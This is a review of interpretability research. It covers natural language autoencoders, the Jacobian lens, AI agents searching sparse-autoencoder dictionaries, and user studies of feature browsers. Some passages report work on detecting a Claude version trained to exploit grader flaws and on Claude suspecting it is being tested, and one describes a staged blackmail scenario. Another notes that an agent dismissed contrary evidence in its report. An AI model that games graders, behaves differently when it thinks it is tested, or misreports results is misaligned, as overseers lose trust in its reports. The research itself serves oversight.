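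The score doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore started by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which guessed what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This step alone gave a score of 0.3–0.4. After the full training, they checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

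Researchers used NLAs to help explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, a user wrote about drinking vodka alone at 3 a.m., and Claude replied in Russian. The NLA's explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected faulty training data, and later found foreign prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. A feature search might also have turned up a Russian feature, but someone would have had to notice it among the other features active on those tokens.

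### How much of the text is true?

Many of the details in NLA explanations are invented. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source the passage didn't mention, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were accurate 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about named entities and 24% for claims about details.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens, because these are more often true. They also tried using the reconstructor to check claims. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether any one claim was true.

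These checks cover only claims about the input. Claims about the model itself, such as that Claude suspects it is being tested, are much harder to check. The researchers tested such claims indirectly by rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. The share of transcripts whose NLA explanations mentioned a test fell or stayed the same in all 11. The NLA also flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which Claude never mentioned a test in its output. This is good evidence that the explanations track something about Claude's state, but it supports comparisons between sets of transcripts much better than it supports any particular sentence in an explanation.

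The training goal is also a problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Suppose, for example, that the verbalizer writes "a recipe" for every passage about dogs and "a dog" for every recipe. The reconstructor can learn the swap and rebuild the activations just as well as it could from correct descriptions.

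Zhang and Turner, in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, came close to building such an NLA. They trained one on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, but had Claude write false summaries for the first stage. Its final score was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, although a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible. Even the normal NLA's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% while it was training to rebuild activations.

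One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the passage's last word correctly. Another NLA, trained only on the closing paragraph of each summary, which describes that word, scored 0.67. A few correct details may therefore be enough for a good score, regardless of the rest of the text.

Zhang and Turner used a small model and a fifth as many training documents as Anthropic, so their figures probably understate how well the best NLAs perform. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA made far more accurate claims, but its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61, so the score is still a poor guide to accuracy.

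Researchers are trying to reduce the false claims in written readouts. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) train the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that could fit a text instead of a single best guess, and report that this limits the growth of invented claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims with extensions such as reading several layers and positions together. They also found that long training can make natural language autoencoders (NLAs) worse at some auditing tasks.

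### Words the model is disposed to say

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary at each layer and token. It can't produce a false sentence because it doesn't write sentences. Gurnee and colleagues designed it to find concepts that the model could put into words, even if it isn't about to say them (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

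The method improves on the logit effects shown on feature pages, which ignore everything that later layers do. The researchers ran 1,000 prompts through the model and calculated how a tiny change to the activation at layer $\ell$ would change the final layer, at the same token and later ones. They averaged the results into one matrix, $\mathbf{J}_\ell$. The score for token $t$ is then

$$\text{score}_t = \mathbf{u}_t \cdot \text{norm}(\mathbf{J}_\ell\,\mathbf{h})$$

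where $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the token's row in the output matrix, as before, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step.

Suppose an activation is (3, 1), and the rows for "bridge" and "river" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ignoring the rescaling, the ordinary calculation gives "bridge" a score of 3 and "river" a score of 1. But if later layers typically swap the two numbers, $\mathbf{J}_\ell\mathbf{h}$ is (1, 3), and "river" scores higher. $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ is averaged over many prompts because the aim is to find what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, not its effect in one text.

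The viewer is a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Each cell shows the top-ranked word, and users can pin a word to follow its rank. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appear in successively later layers. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63 inside the model, its top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 instead gave 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The answer changed according to which step 63 replaced, so the lens had shown values that the model was using.

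However, the lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token, so it shows "prompt injection", a hidden instruction meant to hijack a model, as two separate words. It also can't show how concepts are related, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model. It never captured more than 10% of the variance in activations, so a blank readout is weak evidence about what else the model represents.

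*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, calls the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them. The reviewer's team reproduced several results on an open Qwen model and found that they could try the method on a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour. In a comment on the review, another user reports testing whether the lens could detect that a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method based on word counts, but this lead was smaller than the margin set in advance.

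*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the lens was worse than the ordinary calculation at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers tested. This is weaker evidence against the lens than the title suggests, because the lens is also meant to find words that the model might say much later. But the result does mean that the lens's top word shouldn't be read as a prediction of the next one.

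### Agents that search the dictionary

The best measure so far of how well agents find features comes from Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*. They gave ten AI agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or job postings, and asked them to find the best feature for each among 131,072 in a Gemma Scope dictionary. An agent could write its own texts, see which features were most active on them, and compare candidates. The researchers then scored its choice on new texts, alongside reference features that experts had selected using Neuronpedia:

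| Measure | Reference features | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strength on the concept, relative to other features | 100 | 75.35 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Separating the concept from other texts | 98.92 | 92.91 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering the model towards the concept | 57.75 | 31.47 (Grok 4.6) |
| Overall | 85.56 | 65.82 (Kimi K3) |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts. They were much worse at finding features for steering, but they couldn't try steering during the search. Earlier work on choosing steering features found that a feature's inputs are a poor guide to its effects. The reference scores also don't show how well a person would do with the same tools and time.

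Some of the agents' tests were excellent. Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature for cats and found one with an activation of 33 on a sentence about a cat. It then tried "Copycat killer", which gave 44, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 25. It concluded that the feature was responding to the letters "cat" and chose another.

The same agent also chose a "Portuguese" feature that was more active on the agent's English control text (4.5) than on its Portuguese text (3.8). Another agent, GLM-5.2, picked a feature for clinical symptoms that had an activation of 70 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, which the agent dismissed in its report as negligible. In both cases the agent ran the right test but misread the result. More capable models tended to score higher (a rank correlation of 0.8 with a broad index of model performance), so newer models will probably make fewer such mistakes.

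Other agents start with a feature and work out what it does. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DAFI, which can begin with Neuronpedia's examples. It writes texts that should activate the feature and similar ones that shouldn't, tests how the feature changes the output, and revises its explanation for up to ten rounds. After DAFI had built up a set of reusable strategies, its explanations passed every test for 92% of new features, up from 58%.

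That figure is probably generous, because the agent sees its test results and keeps revising until it passes. But two researchers rated 40 of the accounts without seeing the scores, and they agreed with the pass-or-fail verdict on how inputs and effects were connected in 95% and 92.5% of cases. DAFI also found that 71% of the features it could describe reliably had different meanings on the input and output sides, which a single short label would hide.

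DAFI uses about 758,000 tokens per feature. At that rate, a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 12 billion tokens, and all 30 million features in Gemma Scope would take about 23 trillion. For now, someone still has to decide which features justify using that many tokens.

### Do people still need to see the evidence?

One argument against browsing by hand is that AI agents can do more work than most visitors to Neuronpedia would have the patience for. In Tan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of 115 texts per concept, and Claude Opus 5 compared 80 candidate features.

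Feature lists may also be the wrong input for an agent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate a version of Claude trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. Agents with an NLA could discover this training goal without seeing the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help, because they revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea connecting them.

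Raw examples can also mislead people. Gurnee and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest examples were passages of scientific prose, so someone browsing might well have labelled it "technical writing". The J-lens gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" for the same feature, and the passages included hoaxes and April Fools' papers. When the researchers suppressed the feature in a staged blackmail scenario, Claude called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

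Even so, a person can do more with a feature page than with a written readout. The examples and activations are records of what the SAE computed, and anyone can reread them, reject the label or type in a counterexample. An NLA's explanation comes without such records. A reader can check its claims about the input against the input itself, but has to test its claims about the model another way, such as by editing the explanation, rebuilding the activation and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", it worked about half the time.

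Using one readout to check another helps only if someone can settle their disagreements. Gurnee and colleagues gave an investigating agent either NLA or J-lens readouts and scored its answers on 18 claims about Claude. The agent did about equally well with either readout in four of six cases. But in the vodka conversation, the agent with the J-lens concluded that nothing specifically Russian was present before "vodka", and lost points for it. The researchers had taken the correct answers from the earlier NLA study, so the agent would have lost those points even if the NLA was wrong. The champagne test gives some reason to trust the NLA's readout over the J-lens's, but only because the researchers went back and changed the conversation.

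People probably no longer need to do most of the searching, but they still need to be able to inspect the evidence for any conclusion they plan to act on. An agent's report should therefore show its test texts and the activations they produced. With such a report from GLM-5.2, a reader could have seen the activation of 70 next to a medical history with no symptoms, and rejected the feature without knowing how the agent had found it.

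## What do people learn when researchers watch them use a browser?

People need to be able to read a feature page to check the evidence behind a label or an agent's report, but researchers have rarely tested how well they can. When researchers build a new tool, they usually invite a few people who already know what an SAE is, let them use it for less than an hour and ask what they thought of it.

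*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) and *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) both report studies in which researchers watched people use a browser. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) instead reports an online survey in which people had to predict a feature's activations.

| Study | Participants | Task | Measure |
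|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 12 computer science students | Find the feature closest to "negative emotions", then explore a topic of their choice, for 20 minutes each | Ratings out of 5, interviews |
| Kerrigan and colleagues | 5 doctoral students who study interpretability | Explore a news classifier freely for 30 minutes | Usability score out of 100, interviews |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | 21 people, 16 of them in the analysis | Name two features from images, then predict their activations on new images | Correlation with the real activations |

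### Looking for a concept

Li and colleagues' tool, ConceptViz, starts from a concept instead of a feature. The user types a word such as "plant", and GPT-4o suggests a more precise wording. The tool compares the query with Neuronpedia's labels for SAEs at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and recommends the layers where the most labels closely match. The user then picks a feature from a map, reads its examples, tests it on new text and tries steering with it.

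One of its charts helps users check a label by plotting how strongly each example activates the feature against how closely the example's meaning matches the label. An example that activates the feature strongly but matches the label poorly suggests that the label has missed something. In a demonstration, an expert opened a feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics" and found one such example, in which "plant" meant a factory. The expert concluded that the feature mainly responds to the word "plant", which the label doesn't show.

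The students in the main study liked the tool. Their average ratings for the ten questionnaire statements ranged from 4.33 (easy to learn) to 4.67 (would use it again), and nobody rated any statement below 3. Most said they enjoyed exploring, and many said they came across feature behaviour they weren't looking for. One student found the examples that didn't match their labels especially useful. Another pointed out that it can take several steering attempts to learn anything.

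Li and colleagues don't report which features the students chose for "negative emotions", how long they took or whether they agreed with one another. On average, the students gave 4.42 to a statement that the tool helped them understand what features mean, but a student who had misunderstood a feature might well have given the same rating. The students also didn't do the same task with Neuronpedia's ordinary pages, so we can't tell from the ratings whether ConceptViz is an improvement.

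Everyone in the study had taken part in research on language models and knew something about SAEs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that beginners might have problems that these students didn't.

### Looking for a model's mistakes

Kerrigan and colleagues built their tool, SAEfarer, for models that sort text into categories. In the study, the model sorted news articles into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. Its SAE had 6,144 features.

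SAEfarer ranks features by their connection to a particular mistake. Suppose a user wants to know why the model classifies some technology articles as business. For each feature, the tool calculates

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{technology articles called business that activate the feature}}{\text{all articles that activate the feature}}$$

If a feature fires in 50 articles and 20 of them are technology articles that the model classified as business, the feature's score is 40%. This makes the feature worth looking at but, as Kerrigan and colleagues recognise, it doesn't show that the feature caused the mistakes.

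Each student had a two-hour video call, with a tutorial and practice questions before the 30 minutes of exploration. They found the rankings helpful, though it wasn't obvious how to rank features by their overall error rate. On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire about ease of use, they gave the tool scores from 70 to 90, with an average of 79, which counts as "good".

The students' complaints are more informative than their scores. SAEfarer shows only a few words around the strongest activation, and students often asked to see the whole article. Some found features with high error rates where the model's confusion looked reasonable from the snippets. Without the full text, they couldn't tell whether the model was wrong or the dataset had the article in the wrong category, which is a serious problem in a tool for finding a model's mistakes.

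Even the researchers may have misread a snippet. One of their illustrations shows a space-shuttle feature with a weaker activation on the phrase "like something from the uss enterprise". This sounds more like the spaceship from *Star Trek* than the aircraft carrier they take it to be. The rest of the article would probably settle the question.

Short snippets also make features harder to test. If a user copies a snippet into SAEfarer's test box, the activations may not match the original, as with Tian and colleagues' trimmed examples. A student whose test failed might have misunderstood the feature, or might have understood it but left out context that the feature depends on.

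Some features may have had no clear meaning. One student called SAEfarer "a nice tool" but said it would "be limited by the quality of the SAEs". Kerrigan and colleagues agree that they could improve the SAEs, for example by trying other sizes and levels of sparsity.

Most of the students also wanted to see every feature that was active on a given text, which Neuronpedia already allows. Others wanted to find features that are often active together, and one wanted to know which of these groups coincide with the model's errors. This makes sense because a model may misclassify an article about a technology company's profits only when its technology and finance features are both active.

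Five people are enough to reveal the most common problems with a tool. A problem that affects half of all users has about a 3% chance of affecting none of the five ($0.5^5 \approx 0.03$), and one that affects a fifth of users has a 33% chance. The sample is too small to show how common each problem is, and people who build classifiers professionally might explore the model differently.

Kerrigan and colleagues checked during the practice questions that the students could read the charts, but they didn't score what the students later concluded about the news classifier. Researchers could test such conclusions by planting a fault in the model. For example, they could train it on data in which every article that mentions Tuesday is labeled as sports, then compare how many people find the fault using SAEfarer with how many find it just by reading the misclassified articles.

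### Predicting what a feature will do

Chiaburu and colleagues did check whether people were right. They trained an SAE on a vision model's activations for bird photographs and chose two features, one for tree branches and one for water.

For each feature, participants saw five photographs, each divided into a grid of 16 squares. Each square showed the feature's activation as 0 (low), 1 (medium) or 2 (high). Participants wrote down what they thought the feature responded to, then filled in the numbers for ten new photographs. Five of these activated the feature strongly, and the researchers picked the other five at random. The survey took about 25 minutes on average.

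Most participants correctly named branches and water. Their predictions were less impressive. The table gives the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect, and compares participants with Gemma, which did the same tasks using written captions of the squares:

| Feature | Participants' average | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Water | 0.63 | 0.88 |

So someone can find the right name for a feature and still predict it only moderately well. Nobody can tell from the word "branches" whether a square with one thin twig should get a 0, a 1 or a 2. One participant, looking at the water feature, could see what separated 0 from 1 but not 1 from 2.

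Vague descriptions may also have made it harder to recognise when a feature was inactive. In six of the 20 photographs, the feature scored 0 in every square. Seven of the 16 participants correctly marked all or almost all of these photographs as blank, and Chiaburu and colleagues noticed that these seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others. One participant described the first feature as "background/tree", which would fit almost any photograph of a bird outdoors.

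Most people would probably do worse than these averages. The researchers left out five of the 21 participants because their descriptions of both features were missing or too vague, such as "an object part". Excluding them was reasonable for comparing descriptions with Gemma's, but it probably removed the people who had learned least. The two features were also among the most active in the SAE, and both had an obvious visual theme.

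Knowing when a feature fires also isn't enough to predict what the model will do. A participant who knows exactly when the water feature fires still doesn't know whether it makes the vision model more likely to mistake a photograph of a gull for one of a duck.

None of the three studies tested whether people understood the model better after browsing. To find out, researchers could ask people to predict the model's answers to new inputs before and after using a browser. They would also need a comparison group that spent the same time using the model without a browser, since people might learn as much from that.

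### What is known about beginners

Nobody appears to have published a study of what beginners learn from a feature browser. Nor do there seem to be published results on what visitors learned from Google DeepMind's introductory demo, *Exploring the Inner Workings of Gemma 2*, which is still on Neuronpedia, from Goodfire's retired Llama 3 preview, or from the introduction to SAEs by Hussein and colleagues.

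Neuronpedia's old labelling game offers only indirect evidence of what people learn. Its players often beat GPT-4 at writing labels, but there is no record of whether they got better at predicting what GPT-2 would write.

The best evidence on lay users comes from displays that don't use SAE features. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) compared an ordinary chatbot interface with one that showed people a chart of a chatbot's likely personality while they designed the chatbot. The online study of 80 people found that they misjudged how strongly their own instructions would bring out traits such as empathy.

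In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), the same researchers, from the MIT Media Lab, used 246 participants to test a chart that updates during a conversation. This seems to be the research behind Drift Calibrator, a tool that Neuronpedia announced in October 2026 as a collaboration with the lab.

The chart covers six traits of a chatbot that runs on Llama 3.1 8B: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. To find a direction for empathy, the researchers instructed the model to be empathetic in some replies and cold in others, and subtracted the average activation for the second group from the average for the first. The chatbot's score at any point in a conversation is

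$$s = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the trait's direction and $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation on the last token before the chatbot replies. If $\mathbf{v} = (2, 0)$ and $\mathbf{a} = (1, 3)$, the score is 2/4 = 0.5. The software then rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1, so that users can compare traits.

This is much easier to use than a feature browser. Participants saw six traits that researchers had chosen, named and tested, whereas a visitor to Neuronpedia has to find a feature among millions and decide whether to believe its label.

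### The experiment with 246 people

Participants talked to two chatbots, an ordinary assistant and one with instructions to be bold and play any character the user suggested. In the first session, everyone chatted with one of them for ten minutes without a chart. For the second session, with the other chatbot, the researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. A control group of 81 saw only definitions of the traits, 85 saw a fixed chart that the software had calculated from the chatbot's instructions, and 80 saw a chart that updated after every message and included a history of each trait. Participants rated the chatbot on all six traits before and after each chat.

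The researchers measured how far each person's ratings were from the model's internal scores. In the first session, the typical error rose after people chatted with the chatbot, from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing chatbot.

In the second session, people with either chart had smaller errors than the control group, with a standardised difference of 0.36. This means a randomly chosen person with a chart would be closer to the internal scores than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the charts had no effect. People with the updating chart did better than people with the fixed one by a similar margin (0.32) on the main measure, which used the average scores over the whole conversation. The charts helped mostly with the role-playing chatbot.

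People in the control group also became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, while those with charts didn't. Karny and colleagues suggest that the charts limited overconfidence. This is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak, because the control group's increase was only just statistically significant and the researchers don't report a direct test of whether the groups' changes differed.

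A bigger problem is that the charts showed participants the same kind of scores that the researchers used as the correct answers. Karny and colleagues reply that people couldn't simply copy the answers, because they had to combine changing scores over a whole conversation. That is true of the updating chart, but combining its scores still only requires reading the chart. The experiment shows that ordinary people can follow a display of a model's internal scores and remember roughly what it showed, but not that they became better judges of what the chatbot did. The result is still useful for anyone designing such a display.

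For example, one participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator. They ignored the updating chart, called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The internal score for empathy was negative throughout, averaging −0.38, so the experiment counted the rating as a large error. But Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the replies read as supportive, and the participant may have described them accurately.

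Another participant, who had the fixed chart, found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" even though the chart showed slight empathy. In this case the internal score matched the participant's impression, because it had fallen sharply when the conversation turned to personal finance. The fixed chart couldn't show that change, so the participant learned more about the chatbot's empathy from its replies than from the chart.

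Whether the first participant made a mistake depends on how well the internal scores track behaviour. Karny and colleagues had Claude write chatbot instructions for each trait at levels from 1 to 10, and found that the scores rose closely with the intended levels. Three people rated a sample of the instructions, and their ratings were typically within about one point of those levels. This is good evidence that the scores reflect a chatbot's instructions, but weaker evidence that they reflect its individual replies in a free conversation.

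In simulated chats, messages written to make the assistant more empathetic raised its empathy score by 0.66 on average, while those written to make it more sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by only 0.06. The replies may not have become much more sycophantic, or they may have changed in ways the score did not detect. Independent readers could rate the replies to find out which. Researchers could then use such ratings, instead of the internal scores, to test whether a chart helps people judge a chatbot better.

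## How does the design of the page change what people conclude?

In the chatbot experiment, people's ratings depended partly on whether their chart was fixed or updated after every message. Designers of feature pages make similar choices about which examples to show, how much surrounding text to include, how to colour the text and where to put the label. Researchers have rarely tested these choices on feature pages, so most of the evidence comes from related displays, such as images that activate a vision model.

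### Showing only the strongest examples

The best-known warning about top-activating examples comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran more than 600,000 sentences from four collections of text through the model and listed the ones that activated each neuron most strongly. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the theme depended on where the sentences came from:

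| Source | What the strongest examples had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They asked what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They began with the date of an event |
| Novels | Someone took an object out of a pocket or case |

The researchers counted an average of 2.5 different themes per neuron across the four collections. A visitor who saw only one of these lists would have formed a clear idea of the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

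Another experiment tested whether clear themes are more common for neurons than for random directions in BERT's activation space. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were the strongest examples for a neuron, the strongest examples for a random direction, or random sentences. Both annotators saw a theme in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions. A theme therefore shows that the sentences resemble one another, but not that the model uses that neuron to represent what they share.

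BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences about the same subject cluster together. The ten sentences that activate a neuron most will probably come from one cluster and share its subject, even if the neuron has nothing to do with that subject. Another collection of text has different clusters, so its top ten sentences will be about something else.

The two annotators also imagined some of the themes. Both saw a theme in 14% of the random sets, and only one did in another 38%. A person working alone would therefore see a theme in about a third of random sets.

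BERT's neurons do track some words consistently. In any one collection, 23–30% of the neuron–word pairs tested showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% did so in all four, but that is still far more than chance would produce. SAE features are inactive on most text, so they should be less prone to the illusion than these neurons, but it could still affect them when a page takes all its examples from one kind of text.

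A list of top examples also leaves out weaker activations, which are harder to understand. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured this with an intruder test. A person reads five snippets of 32 tokens each, four of which activate a feature about equally strongly, and has to find the one that doesn't activate it. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. People averaged 65% overall and 78% on the highest activation ranges, and accuracy was up to 20% higher for the strongest examples than for the weakest.

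The weaker examples are harder to interpret but still quite meaningful. However, the human judges were the researchers themselves, so ordinary visitors might find the test harder, and the 56 features came from a very small language model.

In another version, all five snippets activated the feature, but one came from a different part of the activation range. Llama 3.1 70B took this test in place of people. It found a very weak example among very strong ones 51% of the time, but a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The strong examples seem to establish a theme that makes the weak one stand out, while weak examples don't. If people read the same way, a page should show strong examples first and then weaker ones.

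Experiments with images measure more directly how little people learn about the rest of a unit's range from its top examples. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people the nine photographs that activated a unit most strongly and the nine that activated it least, then asked them to choose which of two new photographs would activate it more. When the new photographs were also extreme cases, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

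The researchers then made the new photographs slightly less extreme, taking the stronger ones from the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, even though these photographs still activated the unit more than almost all others did. This may be partly because the two photographs differed less, but someone who understood the unit should have coped better with such a small change.

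### Photographs and artificial images

OpenAI's Microscope showed artificial images alongside real ones. Supporters of this method hoped the artificial images would isolate the cause of a unit's response. A photograph of a dog's face can't show whether the unit responds to the face or just the eyes, but an artificial image might contain only eyes.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared photographs with artificial images, using the same two-choice task and the vision model InceptionV1. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing photographs and 82% after seeing artificial images. They were also more confident with photographs and answered almost four seconds faster.

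A second experiment with 23 people varied how many images they saw. With only the single strongest image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 64% for artificial images. With nine of the strongest images and nine of the weakest, it rose to 91% and 72%. People who knew about vision models did no better than people who didn't.

Photographs may have had an advantage in this task, because the new images were photographs too. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tried a task that should have favoured artificial images. They took two copies of a photograph, covered a square patch in a different place on each, and asked people which copy would activate the unit more. To answer, people needed to know which part of the photograph caused the activation.

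People were right 60% of the time with no examples, 68% with artificial images and 66–67% with photographs or a mixture. Always choosing the version that left the main object more visible would have scored 63%. Examples of either kind therefore helped people only slightly with a question about causes, and artificial images had no real advantage over photographs.

In the 2023 experiments, with more than 1,900 participants, photographs were more helpful for all seven of the vision models tested with both kinds of image. Browsers for language models already use real text, so they mostly avoid this problem. But some newer tools test labels with artificial sentences, such as the one packed with film titles containing "Hates". These are useful as tests, but a page that used them as its main examples would give a poor idea of what the feature does on ordinary text.

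### Images that deceive the viewer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that someone who controls a model can make the artificial images for its units show almost anything. For example, they built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs, but its artificial image shows a doughnut.

The trick uses an existing feather unit $F$, an existing doughnut unit $D$ and a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for artificial images. The new unit's activation works out as

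$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big)$$

where $k$ is a large number, say 1,000. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first part is zero and the second is just $F$. If the feather unit's activation is 8, the new unit's activation is also 8. For an artificial image, $E$ is 0, and only the doughnut part remains. Software that searches for the image with the strongest response therefore draws a doughnut.

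The researchers did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and the model's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A variation of the method could make the images show the *Mona Lisa*. In theory, a company could use this to hide something from an outside auditor, though the researchers don't know whether that threat is realistic.

The researchers also found a related problem in an unaltered InceptionV1. If an artificial image of a cat shows how the model recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. But in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the artificial images produced activations no more similar to those from matching photographs than photographs of unrelated things did. The test covered only artificial images made for units in the last layer, where the researchers knew what each unit was supposed to detect.

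Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for most kinds of function, knowing the highest and lowest points isn't enough to predict the values in between. The proof is about artificial images that produce a unit's strongest and weakest responses, but the same reasoning applies to a list of top texts. Two features could share their top 20 texts and still respond differently to the next thousand.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using artificial images to explore a model, not to confirm a theory about it, and always combining them with real examples. Even this doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion, because other researchers have shown that people can manipulate which real images rank highest.

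### Several explanations side by side

Feature pages usually combine examples with a histogram, promoted tokens and similar features, which ought to help readers notice when one of these misleads them. A study of a much simpler model suggests that it may not. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit. They saw three charts for one applicant:

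- an importance chart, which shows how much each factor contributed to the score
- a counterfactual chart, which shows the smallest changes that would produce a better score
- a set of curves, which show how the score would change if one factor changed and the rest stayed the same

People mostly understood what each chart showed, but when they needed information it didn't contain, they tended to invent a way of reading it from the chart. All nine used the shape of the curves to judge which factors had mattered most to the applicant's score, though the curves can't show this.

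Even when the three charts were side by side and together contained all the answers, people often picked the one they found most intuitive and used it for every question. One participant ranked the factors from the curves, saw that the importance chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves were the right place to look. Another found the importance chart confusing and ignored it.

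Something similar could easily happen on a feature page. On Neuronpedia's bridge page, a visitor could take the match between the label and the promoted tokens as confirmation that the feature makes Gemma output "bridge", when the match probably only reflects the word Gemma has just processed. This is an inference from nine interviews about a different kind of display, and nobody seems to have tested it.

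Xuan and colleagues then tested a remedy with 316 people online. Each person studied either the importance chart or the curves. Some also had a chatbot that explained when the chart couldn't answer their question, and others had a version that then showed them a chart that could. Everyone later answered questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The table shows how often they recognised that a question was impossible to answer from their chart:

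| Help during practice | Importance chart | Curves | Average time for the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% | 10.1 minutes |
| Chatbot explains the chart's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% | 15.7 minutes |
| Chatbot also shows a suitable chart | 65.7% | 60.6% | 16.2 minutes |

People with a chatbot had to ask it at least ten questions, so some of their improvement may come from spending longer with the charts. But people spent about the same time with either chatbot, so time can't explain the difference between the two. People with the full chatbot also did better on questions that their chart could answer, so their improvement didn't come only from answering "cannot tell" more often.

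### Short snippets and coloured words

Tian and colleagues found that many features stop firing on trimmed versions of their examples. The effect on readers is less certain. Kerrigan and colleagues' participants asked for more context, but there appears to be no experiment in which people saw the same feature with short and long snippets and then predicted its behaviour.

The evidence about colour is better. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 short reviews with every word shaded. The shading was supposed to show how much each word had influenced a model, but the researchers had chosen it at random. The participants rated the importance of one word in each review from 1 to 7.

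The ratings should have depended only on the shade, but people tended to give short words lower ratings, perhaps because they cover a smaller coloured area. Capital letters, the word's position and the number of reviews a person had already rated also affected the ratings. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* reproduced the word-length effect in 2023 with sentences from Wikipedia.

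The shading on a feature page shows how strongly the feature activates on each token, not how much it affects the model's output. Readers have to judge that effect from the same shading, so they may pay too little attention to a feature's response to "of" or a comma, and too much to its response to "Francisco".

The colour scale could matter even more, although none of these experiments tested it. Suppose a feature's highest recorded activation is 80, but in one snippet it peaks at 4 on a single word. If the darkest orange stands for 80, that word will look almost white. If the darkest orange stands for the highest activation in the snippet, the same word will look as important as any on the page. Readers need to know which scale the page uses.

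### Labels and hand-picked features

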